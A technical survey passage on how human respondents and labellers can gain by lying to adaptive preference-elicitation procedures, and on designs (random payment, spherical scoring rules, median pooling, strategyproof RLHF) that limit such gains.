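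Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study several sources of labels, each with its own bias. They add up how far a source's choice probabilities differ from the ideal ones over K comparisons, and call the limit on this total ω. A source that is off by one percentage point on each of 10,000 comparisons has a total of 100. With M sources, regret is of order

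√(K/M) + ω.

Going from one source to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves the second at 100. Extra labellers average out random mistakes, but they can't remove a bias that all of them share. A learner that ignores the bias can have far higher regret, of order ω√K, which in this example is as large as K. The bound also takes ω as given, so it doesn't cover labellers who choose their answers to steer the result.

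Another problem is that these methods minimise regret, which doesn't match what training needs. A learner with low regret soon shows people two good responses at a time. In the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues, two selection rules of this kind produced worse training data than random pairs. The wide-gap rules that saved the most labels have no comparable guarantee against false answers.

Developers could instead try to control who answers which question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together, since some people's answers are more informative than others'. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* presents a method that selects informative examples while keeping expected errors below a limit, and assigns them to suitable labellers. The tests used classification tasks, and a model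 of the labellers' behaviour generated most of the labels, so they give only indirect evidence that the method would work on preference data.

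## A respondent who lies to steer later questions

The error-tolerant methods described so far take false answers as given and limit the damage. But an adaptive interview can itself create a reason to lie. If a respondent will receive something she has chosen, answering falsely now may get her better offers later.

A fixed questionnaire avoids this problem if the experimenter pays the respondent according to her answer to one question drawn at random. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) cites a proof that honesty is then her best strategy, under the mild condition that a better result on one question, with the rest unchanged, never makes the whole package worse for her. Her answer to a question matters only if the experimenter draws that question, and lying could then only replace the option she prefers with one she likes less.

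### Two bets on the weather

Echenique and Prasad show that a respondent can gain by lying with as few as two adaptive questions. To restate their example as bets, suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. An experimenter who wants to learn that number lets her choose between $10 if it rains and $10 if it stays dry.

Suppose she honestly picks "dry". The experimenter next tests whether she thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain by offering her a choice between $15 if it rains and $7.50 if it stays dry. If she had picked "rain", the second choice would have been between $7.50 for rain and $15 for dry weather. The experimenter pays out one of the two bets at random.

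| | First bet | Second bet | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $10 if dry, worth $7.00 | $7.50 if dry, worth $5.25 | $6.13 |
| Lying first | $10 if rain, worth $3.00 | $15 if dry, worth $10.50 | $6.75 |

The lie earns her 10% more, and the experimenter concludes that she puts the chance of rain between 50% and 67%. If only the second bet counted, lying would double her earnings.

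In general, let α₁ be the probability she gives to rain and α₂ the probability she gives to dry weather, with $10 as the unit. She expects to earn 7α₂/8 if she answers honestly and α₁/2 + 3α₂/4 if she lies, so lying earns her more when α₁/α₂ is above 1/4. Echenique and Prasad show this for ratios between 1/4 and 1/2, which correspond to a 20% to 33% chance of rain. The same calculation holds for any ratio between 1/4 and 1, and by symmetry a similar result holds for people who think rain is more likely. Everyone who puts the chance of rain between 20% and 80% therefore gains by lying, except someone at exactly 50%.

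Answering honestly costs the respondent money because it leads the learner to offer her favourite bet on worse terms. The learner has to keep worsening the terms of whichever bet she prefers to find the odds at which she would switch. A binary search moves towards the odds at which she is indifferent, where being free to choose is worth nothing to her.

### A halving search for the price of a lottery

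Economists often measure attitudes to risk by finding the sure amount that a person values as much as a lottery. Suppose the lottery is a coin toss for $0 or $80, and the possible sure amounts are $10, $20 and so on up to $70. A woman values the lottery at $30 and takes the sure money when indifferent. She would answer questions about all seven amounts on a fixed list, but only three questions in a halving search.

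If she is honest, the search offers her $40, $20 and $30. She takes the $40, chooses the lottery over the $20, and takes the $30. If the experimenter picks one of these questions at random and pays out her choice, she gets $40 a third of the time and something worth $30 to her otherwise.

Now suppose she answers as if she valued the lottery at $50. The search offers her $40, $60 and $50. She refuses the first and takes the other two, so she ends up with a lottery worth $30, or $60, or $50, each a third of the time. Whatever her exact attitude to risk, that is better than honesty. For a typical curve of diminishing value, the lie is worth about 40% more to her. (With the fixed list, refusing the $40 would bring no better offers in return.)

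She has told only one lie, when she refused the $40. A learner that allowed for one false answer would go back and test lower amounts, and if she answered those questions honestly, it would recover her true value. But if honest answers would bring her worse offers, she would do better to keep lying.

### Correcting a predictable lie

If the learner can work out exactly how much a person will exaggerate, it can subtract the exaggeration. Echenique and Prasad start with a slow search that raises the sure amount step by step until she accepts it instead of the lottery. If she values the lottery at $30 and the experimenter later pays her for one question chosen at random, she should refuse $30 and hold out for at least $40. She then gets the lottery if the experimenter draws a question where she refused the sure amount, and more than $30 otherwise.

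How long she holds out depends on her chance of receiving the amount she finally accepts. Echenique and Prasad prove that if this chance falls quickly enough as the amount rises, everyone whose value is on the list overshoots by exactly one step. The learner subtracts that step to recover their values exactly, and its estimates for people whose values lie between two listed amounts are correct to within one step.

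The chances have to fall very steeply. With eight steps from $0 to $80, their condition requires each chance to be less than a sixteenth of the one before, so anyone who held out for $40 would receive it less than once in 4,096 interviews. The usual practice of giving every question asked an equal chance doesn't meet the condition. With equal chances and the simple utility curve that Echenique and Prasad use as their example, someone who values the lottery at $20 and someone who values it at $40 would both hold out for $80. The learner could not tell them apart, so it could not correct the lie.

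The payment in this scheme depends only on the amount the respondent finally settles on, so Echenique and Prasad can replace the slow search with a halving search and keep the same payments. This reduces the number of questions needed for an accuracy of ε from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). The respondent still exaggerates by a step and the learner still subtracts it, so learning is fast even though her answers are not honest.

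The falling chance of payment stops her from lying to get a higher offer. If she simply received what she chose in the last question, she could refuse $40, refuse $60, accept $70 and leave with it.

### Paying for questions that were never asked

The experimenter can also define the full set of possible questions and draw the paid question from it, including questions that the search skipped. Agranov and colleagues describe a version of this by Johnson and co-authors. If the person has already answered the drawn question, her answer decides the payment, and if she hasn't, the experimenter asks it then. The interview grows by at most one question.

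In the lottery example, her lies can no longer change which amounts might count. If she has refused $40 and the experimenter draws it, she gets a lottery worth $30 instead of the $40. Lying can now only hurt her, and the learner still finds her value with three questions. For a problem this small, drawing from the full list looks better than subtracting a predicted lie, because her answers are honest.

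The drawback is that each answer matters less. Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, considered this remedy for an adaptive experiment that asked 30 questions out of 31,626 possible ones. The chance that one of the 30 answers would count was about one in 1,000, so people would have had no reason to lie but hardly any reason to think carefully.

Ray also suggests making early questions more likely to count, because people are most tempted to lie on those. In the weather example, paying for the first bet at least 60% of the time removes the temptation for everyone. Later questions are then less likely to count. If every step of a ten-question interview needed the same 60 to 40 split, the last question would count in about one of every 3,800 interviews.

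### Offers that reward the truth

Echenique and Prasad also look for methods in which honest answers lead to the best final offer. One is an exhaustive search. Suppose the drinker from the earlier example always prefers the drink closer to her one ideal level of sweetness. The learner prepares a drink at every level and offers them in pairs, each time matching the drink she just chose with the next on the list. She gets the drink she chooses in the last pair.

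The order of the drinks is fixed in advance, so a lie can't bring up a better one and can only throw away a drink she prefers. Honesty is exactly optimal, and nothing needs correcting afterwards. The method works whenever the learner can match each candidate set of values with an option so that people always prefer the option whose candidate is closer to their own values. Echenique and Prasad extend it to a wide class of preferences over bundles of goods. But the method needs about as many questions as there are candidates, so 1,024 levels of sweetness take 1,023 comparisons, the same as the fixed list that active questioning was supposed to replace.

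When the aim is to learn someone's beliefs, they get most of the speed back with a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays a forecaster according to her stated probabilities and what then happens. Suppose there are n possible events and she states probabilities β₁ to βₙ. The *spherical scoring rule* pays

βᵢ / ‖β‖ if event i occurs, where ‖β‖ = √(β₁² + … + βₙ²).

Dividing by the length ‖β‖ turns every possible forecast into an arrow of length 1, so all the payment schemes on offer lie on the surface of a sphere. If her true beliefs are α, her expected payment is

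‖α‖ × cos(angle between α and β).

The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so her best forecast points in the same direction as her true beliefs. Because probabilities add up to 1, the only forecast in that direction is the truthful one. Her expected payment falls as the angle between her forecast and her true beliefs grows.

The woman expects rain with 30% probability. An honest forecast pays her 0.39 if it rains and 0.92 if it stays dry, which is worth 0.762 to her on average. Claiming 20% is worth 0.752, and claiming 50% is worth 0.707. No offer on the sphere is worth more to her than the honest one. But in the two-bet example, lying gave her access to a $15 prize that she could not have got by answering honestly.

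Their algorithm never asks her to state a probability. It keeps a version space of beliefs and repeats the following steps.

1. Pick a random direction through the space of beliefs, and pick again if it doesn't split the version space.
2. Find two beliefs, both still in the version space, whose payment arrows differ exactly in that direction.
3. Ask which of the two payment schemes she would rather have.
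4. Delete every belief that is inconsistent with her answer.

At the end, the respondent receives the scheme she chose in the last question. If she has been honest, the version space has shrunk to a small region around her true beliefs, so both schemes in that question are nearly the best she could get. If the arrows in the region are at most λ from her own, she falls short of the maximum by at most λ²/2, so she can gain at most that much by lying. If she has pretended to hold quite different beliefs, the final pair comes from the wrong region and pays her less.

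Because the distance is squared, the respondent can gain very little by lying. With five events and an allowed error of 0.1 in the learned beliefs, λ is 0.04 and lying gains her at most 0.0008, compared with the 1 she would earn for a perfect forecast of an event that is certain to happen. Echenique and Prasad also show that if the learner estimates beliefs about three times as precisely as it needs to, then with high probability even someone who lies for the best possible payoff ends up close to the truth, because any lie large enough to matter would lower her payment.

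### The price in questions

A method of learning beliefs that needs fewer questions runs a separate halving search for each event, offering a prize of 1 if the event occurs against varying sure amounts. It takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions but is easy to exploit. Suppose the last search concerns rain. A person who answers as if rain were nearly certain will be offered a large sure amount in the final question, and she takes it. Everyone gains from this lie whatever they believe, so the learner can't recover their true beliefs from their answers. Running the searches in random order doesn't help, since she can wait to see which event comes last.

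To compare methods fairly, Echenique and Prasad count the questions needed to meet two requirements at once. An honest person's beliefs must be learned to within ε, and no strategy may gain more than τ over honesty, both with high probability. The larger of the two counts is the *incentive-compatible query complexity*. For their algorithm it is of order

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

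The maximum includes log(1/τ) because a very strict limit on gains may require more precise learning than the experimenter would otherwise want. This hardly matters in the five-event example, because learning to within 0.1 already makes lying almost worthless.

The table leaves out constant factors and uses ε = 0.1, base-2 logarithms and a value of τ that adds no questions. The exhaustive search goes through a fine grid of candidate beliefs.

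| Events, n | Separate halving searches | Spherical scoring rule | Ratio | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 1.4 | 400 |
| 5 | 28 | 150 | 5 | 300 million |
| 10 | 66 | 700 | 11 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 1,000 | 66,000 | 66 | 10³⁰⁰ |

The bounds that Echenique and Prasad state for their algorithm and for the fast but exploitable ones differ by a factor of about √n log n, where n is the number of events, and √n is polynomial in n. Their abstract describes this gap as "only subpolynomial factors". That description fits if the number of events stays fixed while the accuracy improves, because both bounds then grow in proportion to log(1/ε). It also fits if the gap is measured against the huge number of candidate beliefs. But if an experimenter asks about ten events instead of two, the ratio in the table rises from 1.4 to 11.

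The extra √n comes from the disagreement coefficient, which is at most π√n for the random directions the algorithm uses. The proof gives only upper bounds, and Echenique and Prasad do not show that a truthful method needs this many questions. They ask whether some measure of complexity, comparable to the VC dimension, would give the exact number of extra questions that truthfulness requires.

The algorithm makes hard updates, so it is as vulnerable to careless answers as a halving search. A conservative update might fix this without spoiling the incentives, because every offer would still lie on the sphere. But the proof relies on the final question being close to the truth, and it doesn't cover conservative updates.

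### When the payment is not what she cares about

In all these results, the respondent cares only about what the experimenter pays her, but the housing director from earlier sections cares about what the agency does with her answers. Suppose the agency asks her how likely a rehousing programme is to succeed. She thinks the chance is 30%, but a higher estimate would bring the programme more money.

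If the agency pays her by the spherical rule with a top prize of S dollars, moving her forecast a distance λ from the truth costs her S‖α‖λ²/2. If each unit of movement is worth V dollars to her through its effect on the programme, her net gain is

Vλ − S‖α‖λ²/2,

which is largest at λ = V/(S‖α‖). This is never zero. Small lies always pay, because their cost grows with the square of the distance while their benefit grows with the distance itself. A bigger prize only makes the best lie smaller. If pushing the estimate from 30% to about 36% were worth $1,000 to her, the agency would need a top prize of about $260,000 to keep her from claiming more than 33%, and it would pay her some $200,000 on average.

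Honesty about values is even harder to reward than honesty about predictions. The agency can check a prediction by waiting to see whether a programme succeeds, but no later event will show how much weight the director puts on equity. To encourage honesty about values, the learner has to reward people with things they value, such as the drink or the lottery. A housing policy is hard to use as a reward, because adopting a policy is the decision the agency was trying to make.

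The agency could instead make its decision depend less on what it learns. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* studies firms that tailor credit offers, prices or marketing to what they observe about each person. When people change their behaviour to get a better offer, the firm's best rule may be partly random, so that even people who respond well to a treatment on average don't always get it. This lowers the reward for looking like the right kind of customer, but some people who should get the treatment don't.

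### Why error tolerance cannot catch a consistent liar

The director's true weight is 0.30, but she answers every question as if it were 0.05. The learner's first question is the same for everybody, and she answers it as an honest person with a weight of 0.05 would. The learner now has the same record for both of them, so both get the same next question. The same reasoning applies after every answer, so the two records are identical at the end.

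The learner calculates everything from that record, including the estimate, the number of contradictions and the payment, so it must treat the two people alike whatever update rule it uses. Choosing questions at random doesn't help it tell them apart, because both are equally likely to be asked each question. If honest people make random mistakes, the liar can imitate those too.

Any learner guaranteed to find the weight of an honest person at 0.05 will therefore get the director's weight wrong, because her answers fit 0.05 perfectly. In a ten-question halving search, five of her answers are false, which is more than the one-third limit for an adaptive questioner. The learner would not detect her even if the limit were higher, because her answers contain no inconsistency to correct.

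Error tolerance does help against people whose answers are inconsistent. Someone who lies in the first three questions to get better offers, and then chooses honestly among those offers, may give answers that contradict each other. Ray points out that in ten-question experiments, seven honest answers can outweigh three misleading ones. That protects the estimate if the learner updates conservatively, but the person still benefits from lying, and others may learn to do the same.

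To catch a consistent liar, the agency needs evidence from outside the interview, such as the director's past decisions. It could also give weights near 0.05 a low prior probability, so that she would need more false answers to move the estimate there. Honest people with unusual values would then also need more answers before the estimate matched their values.

Echenique and Prasad's definition of truthfulness covers exactly these consistent strategies, so their limit on what a lie can earn applies to them too.

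### Whether people really answer strategically

People change their behaviour when they know that a system is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom they analysed 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the people that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general public's tastes. Before the second session, they also told some people that the system gave more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it gave more weight to how long they played each song.

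People told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. People over 35 reacted about as much as younger people.

This is strong evidence that people adapt to a learner, but only weak evidence that they lie to it. People who press "like" more often may just be stating a real taste more clearly. The songs were also random, so nobody could improve the next song by reacting to the current one. If people had adapted only to get better recommendations, the information about likes and listening time should have changed the behavior of those who expected recommendations more than that of those who didn't, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign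 of this.

The clearest reports of misleading answers come from the survey after the sessions, in which nearly half of the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked, to avoid getting too many similar ones. A learner that takes every click as a direct sign of taste would infer the wrong preferences for these people, even though they want it to learn what suits them.

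Ray tested for profitable lying more directly in an experiment on choices between gambles. The method, BROAD, picked each question to find out which of six theories best described the person. Ray first calculated that in a ten-question version, with 1,024 possible sequences of answers, a person who knew in advance which question would follow each answer and cared only about average winnings could earn at most 8% more than an honest one.

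Ray then told 30 participants that the questions depended on their earlier answers and that they could in theory exploit this, and compared them with 27 who had not been told. The two groups did not differ significantly in which theories fitted them. The informed group earned $9.00 on average and the other group $9.44. Most people said they had not tried to manipulate the questions, and the few who had tried found no effective way to do it.

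Ray also did not find the expected signs of lying. Someone who lies early and answers truthfully later should seem to follow one theory at the start and another at the end, and should take longer over the early questions while working out the lie. Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019) likewise report in *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* that manipulation is difficult and that they found no evidence of it.

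The test was too small to rule out modest gains. An 8% gain would have been about 75 cents, but earnings varied so much that chance alone could have produced a difference of almost $5 between the groups. The warning was meant to reveal lying, but it may also have changed how people chose. In the informed group, the method classified more people as maximising their average winnings, and some said that knowing about the adaptive questions had led them to do so.

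The 8% figure also applies to only one design. In the three-question search for the price of a lottery, the best lie required one refusal and was worth about 40% more than honesty. Before running an interview, a designer can trace every branch of the question tree and calculate the most each type of person could gain by lying. This takes little computation for ten yes-or-no questions.

Agranov and colleagues cite Chapman and colleagues and the BROAD work as evidence that gaming is rare in adaptive experiments. Their own experiment used people's early answers to set the amounts in later questions. They argue that participants were very unlikely to notice the link, because the questions came in varying order and the computer transformed each answer before reusing it. The preferences they measured also resembled those in earlier studies, which would be surprising if many people had lied.

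This defence relies on participants not knowing how the interview works. *Adaptive Experimental Design* (Im, 2025) passes on similar advice to experimenters, that neither the instructions nor the procedure should reveal the link between the tasks. Echenique and Prasad start from the opposite norm, that participants should know as much as possible about the design. Concealment may work for a single session with strangers, but it is a poor basis for an interview that an agency repeats every year with the same officials, or whose rules it has to publish.

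A design that rewards honesty in theory also doesn't guarantee that people will answer honestly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review experiments on whether people answer honestly when theory says they should. The spherical rule could do poorly in such a test, because a woman who believes 30% and claims 20% loses only about 1% of her expected payment, so she has little reason to work out her exact belief. Echenique and Prasad prove their results for people who calculate perfectly, and they did not test the algorithm on real participants.

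## When many people answer and some want to move the result

Suppose the housing agency has five directors and needs one weight on efficiency. A director who answers alone, and wants only the policy she values most, has no reason to lie. With five directors, the agency will settle on a weight between theirs, so each can try to pull the result her way by sounding more extreme than she is.

### Five weights, pooled two ways

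The directors' true weights are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, and each wants the final weight to be as close as possible to her own. The mean is 0.35 and the median, the middle weight, is 0.30. The table shows what happens if four directors report honestly and the one whose true weight is 0.60 changes her report.

| Her report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
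| 1.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

If the agency takes the mean and doesn't limit reports, she can get exactly the result she wants by reporting 1.85, and she could move it as far as she liked with larger reports. The agency's scale stops at 1, so she can only move the result to 0.43, but the weights in a reward model have no natural maximum.

If the agency takes the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating. Her report is already above the median, so raising it doesn't change the result, and lowering it below the median moves the result to the neighbouring report of 0.25, further from what she wants. Directors on the other side can't gain by misreporting either, and the director in the middle already gets the result she wants. A pooling method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median of a single weight is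 strategyproof as long as each person prefers results closer to her own weight.

Suppose instead that all five directors exaggerate, and the agency takes the mean of their reports on its scale of 0 to 1. They settle on reports of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and none of them can do better by changing only her own report. The result is 0.40, only 0.05 from the honest mean. But the agency can no longer tell a director at 0.20 from one at 0.30, so exaggerating harms its knowledge of the directors far more than its decision.

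The median can be less stable than the mean when a group is divided. Suppose the true weights are 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90, and the middle director mistakenly reports 1. The median rises from 0.50 to 0.90, while the mean rises only from 0.50 to 0.60. The median is still strategyproof, because she gains nothing from the false report, but one person's mistake can change it a lot.

### What the median costs honest people

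When everyone answers honestly and opinions follow a bell curve, the median estimates the population's average less accurately than the mean does. With five people, the median's typical error is about 20% larger. In a large group, the median takes about 57% more people to match the mean's accuracy.

The median also ignores how strongly people feel, and this problem remains however many people answer. Suppose 60% of people slightly dislike some feature of a chatbot's responses and give it a weight of −0.1, while 40% like it a lot and give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so the chatbot should have the feature according to the mean but not according to the median. If each person's value is a weighted sum of features, the group's total value depends only on the mean weights, so the median gives the wrong answer here.

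### One labeller against the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for language models and other systems trained on people's comparisons. Each of k labellers values a response by a weighted sum of d known features. Each compares n pairs of responses, with errors that follow the logistic response model. The developer wants the policy (here, a way of responding) with the highest average value to the labellers. A dishonest labeller answers all her comparisons as if she had the same false set of weights.

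Their simplest example has two labellers, and it works equally well with invented features. One labeller cares only about warmth and the other only about brevity. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, while style B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both labellers answer honestly, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer picks A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75. The developer then picks B, which is worth 0.75 to her, while A is worth only 0.5 to her.

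The first labeller is still tempted to lie if the developer helps the worst-off labeller instead of maximising the total. If the second labeller gives both features a weight of 0.5, honest answers again lead to A, because B would give that labeller only 0.375. The first labeller's lie makes A look worthless to her, so the developer switches to B.

One labeller's lie can also deprive the others of nearly all the value they would have received. Suppose there are five labellers, and nobody's weights may exceed 1 in overall size. Four of them give accuracy a weight of 0.25 and care about nothing else. Style A scores almost 1 on accuracy. Style B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on something only the fifth labeller likes, and almost 1 on a feature that nobody cares about. The fifth labeller claims to give that last feature a weight of 1, which makes B's total very slightly higher than A's. She gains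 0.01, and the total value to the group drops from about 1 to 0.01. By making her gain smaller, Kleine Buening and colleagues can bring the share of value lost as close to 100% as they like.

That example needs four people with mild preferences and one who is allowed to claim a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same size, the four honest people would outweigh the liar 4 to 1, and her lie would fail. But rescaling would also make a mild preference count as much as a strong one.

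### Why complete honesty can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy for the k labellers, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training problem into an election. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that involves no chance and can produce at least three different winners is strategyproof only if it always picks the favourite of one fixed voter. Strategyproof rules that use chance are lotteries over rules that follow one fixed voter and rules that only ever choose between the same two options.

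Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite style. Each values her own favourite at 1, a sixth style at 0.99, and every other style at almost nothing. The sixth style is a compromise worth 4.95 in total. Choosing one labeller's favourite, whether that labeller is fixed or drawn at random, gives a total of about 1. A rule that can only choose between two fixed styles will probably miss the compromise if there are many styles. So a method that reliably finds the compromise must let somebody gain by lying in some other situation.

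If the labellers mostly agree, following one of them loses little, and the factor of k doesn't appear. The theorem also requires that lying never pay. A developer who can tolerate small gains from lying and knows something about the available policies can do much better.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable. The method has four steps.

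1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from her own n answers.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that her answers leave plausible. Its width shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).
3. Take the median of the labellers' weights feature by feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

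The guarantee also requires that the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The policy then has as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. Suppose a labeller likes warmth. If the median weight on warmth is positive, she already has what she wants. If it is negative, her honest report is already above the median, so a larger one wouldn't move it and a negative one could only lower it. She can therefore never gain by lying when the weights are exact.

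Real answers are noisy, and that gives her something to gain. If she likes warmth only slightly, the plausible range for her weight may include negative values, and the pessimistic step may count her as disliking it. She can prevent this by answering as if she liked it more. Her gain is at most of order

κ√(d/n),

where κ is small if her comparisons are informative about every policy the developer might choose. With ten features and 1,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.1, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Exaggeration of this kind does the group no harm, because it makes the method less likely to get the direction of her preference wrong.

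If everyone is honest, the policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how informative the comparisons are about the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and only more labellers can reduce it. With ten features and 100 labellers it is about 0.32. The second term falls to the same level only when each labeller has made a million comparisons. This is probably too gloomy, because the proof adds up the errors in all k labellers' weights. If every estimate of a weight is off by at most some amount, their median can't be off by more than that amount either.

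But the first term is too optimistic. The proof assumes that the median approaches the mean as the number of labellers grows, which is true if opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. In the example with weights of −0.1 and 1, the gap stays at 0.44 however many people answer, so the method need not converge to the best policy.

The condition on features is also restrictive. If the housing agency's most efficient policy were also its most equitable, directors who value both efficiency and equity would have nothing to disagree about. The guarantee therefore does not cover the trade-offs that preference elicitation is usually used to settle.

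It also doesn't cover active questioning. Kleine Buening and colleagues fix the comparisons in advance, so no labeller can influence κ. An active learner skips comparisons that seem irrelevant to the leading policies, which can leave κ large, and a labeller's answers affect which comparisons it skips. A weaker standard of honesty, which lets each labeller count on the others to be honest, would suit active learning better. Her comparisons would then need to be informative only about the policy that honest answers would produce.

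### Questions that reveal other people's answers

Asking several people in turn creates opportunities to lie that don't exist when everyone votes at once. Suppose three directors choose between policies A, B and C by approval voting. Each approves as many policies as she likes, the policy with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties. An honest director approves every policy worth at least 0.5 to her.

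The first director is equally likely to approve only A or only C, and the second is equally likely to approve only C or both B and C. The third values A at 1, B at 0.25 and C at 0, so her honest vote is for A alone. Adding B changes the result only if the second director also approves B. It then turns a win for A into a tie between A and B if the first director approves A, and a win for C into a tie between B and C if the first director approves C. If the third director knows that the second approves B but not how the first will vote, she gets 0.5 on average by voting honestly and 0.375 by adding B.

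The agency can save time by stopping as soon as the winner is certain. It asks the first director, then the third if the answer was A, or the second if it was C. This takes 2.25 votes on average instead of three. But if the third director knows she is the last to vote, she also knows that C is about to win. So she approves B as well, because a tie between B and C is worth 0.125 to her, while a win for C is worth nothing.

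Hiding the order is not enough if the agency asks about one policy at a time. Suppose one director is equally likely to approve either policies A and B or policies B and C. To a second director, A is worth 1, B 0.75 and C nothing, so her honest vote is for A and B. If she knows nothing about the first director's answers, that vote is worth 0.81 to her on average, compared with 0.79 if she leaves out B.

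One of the fastest procedures starts by asking the first director about A. If he approves it, the second director's first question is also about A, and otherwise it is about B. So if her first question is about A, she knows he has approved A and B. She then denies approving B, which makes A the outright winner instead of tying with B.

The agency can prevent this by basing each person's next question only on their own earlier answers. Other people's answers may still decide whether it asks that person another question. If people learn nothing beyond their own questions, the interview gives them no new reason to lie. In this example, the agency always asks the second director about B, then C, and then A if it still needs to know, and the average stays at 4.5 questions out of a possible six.

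The rule can make interviews longer, because the learner can't use one person's answers to choose better questions for another. Active training of language models shares answers this way when it fits one reward model to all the labels and uses that model to pick the next pair. A person who is asked late may also guess from the delay that the vote is still open.

Asking people for only part of their preferences might make it harder for them to find a lie that helps them. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) proves that some voting rules are easy to manipulate by changing a whole vote but computationally intractable to manipulate when only some preferences can change. This offers little protection in a vote on three policies, because a director can try every possible answer.

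### What honesty costs when payments are possible

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, count how many more yes-or-no answers a decision needs when people are selfish, even if the organiser can pay or charge them. Suppose two people want the same object. The first values it at $1, $2, $3 or $4, and the second at anything from $0 to $5. If both are honest, three answers are enough to give the object to whoever values it more. The first person gives two answers to identify their value, and the second gives one to say whether theirs is higher.

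If the two are selfish, the price the first person pays must not depend on her own report, or she would report whatever made it lower. The organiser learns only one other thing, who gets the object, so she must face the same fixed price whatever the two values are. If that price is $2.50 or less, someone who values the object at $3 will claim $4 to beat a rival whose value is $3.50. If it is more than $2.50, someone who values the object at $2 will claim $1 to avoid winning against a rival whose value is $1.50. The right price is the rival's value, which the organiser never asks for. Fadel and Segal show that no procedure with three answers works, but five are enough.

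The gap can be much wider for adaptive searches. Suppose the two people reveal their values one binary digit at a time and stop at the first digit that differs. Each round takes two answers and has an even chance of being the last, so the search takes under four answers on average, however precise the values are. But to set prices that keep both people honest, the organiser must sometimes learn one person's exact value. The average number of answers then grows without limit as the values become more precise.

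These results require honesty to be the best strategy even for someone who knows the other person's value. If honesty only has to be best on average, given what each person expects of the other, the organiser needs no extra answers in this problem. The organiser can charge the first person the average of all rival values below her report.

Even this weaker standard can require many more answers when a question reveals what the answer is for. Suppose the agency has one of 1,024 possible goals, and an expert knows which of 1,024 policies achieves each goal. If the expert is honest, the agency can name its goal and she can name the policy, which takes 20 yes-or-no answers. A selfish expert would name her own favourite policy instead. She has no reason to lie if she must match every goal to a policy before she hears which goal matters, but that takes almost 8,800 answers. Fadel and Segal prove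 that any method that keeps her honest needs at least about 410. Payments don't solve the problem, because the agency can't check whether the policy worked before it pays her, and it doesn't know how strongly she prefers her favourite.

They also prove that if honest people need b answers, and some set of payments would make honesty worthwhile if everyone revealed everything, then selfish people need at most 2^b − 1 answers. This is enough because the organiser can ask each person in advance how she would answer every question that might come up. For a ten-question search that is 1,023 questions, the same number as in the fixed list that the halving search replaced.

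Fadel and Segal left open whether honesty could require that much extra communication under the stricter standard, in which honesty is best even for someone who knows the others' values. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can, even with only two people. In the paper's example, Bob holds a string of n binary digits, and the decision depends on Alice's preferences and one of those digits. If both are honest, Alice describes her preferences and Bob answers, which takes about log n bits. But the payments that keep Alice honest must differ across outcomes by amounts that encode Bob's whole string, so computing them takes a number of bits proportional to n.

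Rubinstein and colleagues found a second exponential gap. Honesty can be best for Alice as long as Bob follows the rules, but not if he reacts to her answers in a bizarre way. Making honesty best for her even then can take exponentially more communication.

### Limiting what one person can change

A designer who can't stop people from gaining by lying can still keep the gain small by capping each person's influence. Under one kind of cap, a *Lipschitz condition*, moving one report moves the result by at most a fixed fraction of that distance. The fraction is 1/k for the mean of k reports but 1 for the median, which is why the median could jump from 0.50 to 0.90 in the divided group.

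On a scale from 0 to 1, one of five directors can move the mean by at most 0.2, and one of 100 people by at most 0.01. This limit doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Someone whose true answer is 0.60 still does better by reporting 1, and if many people on one side exaggerate, their small effects add up.

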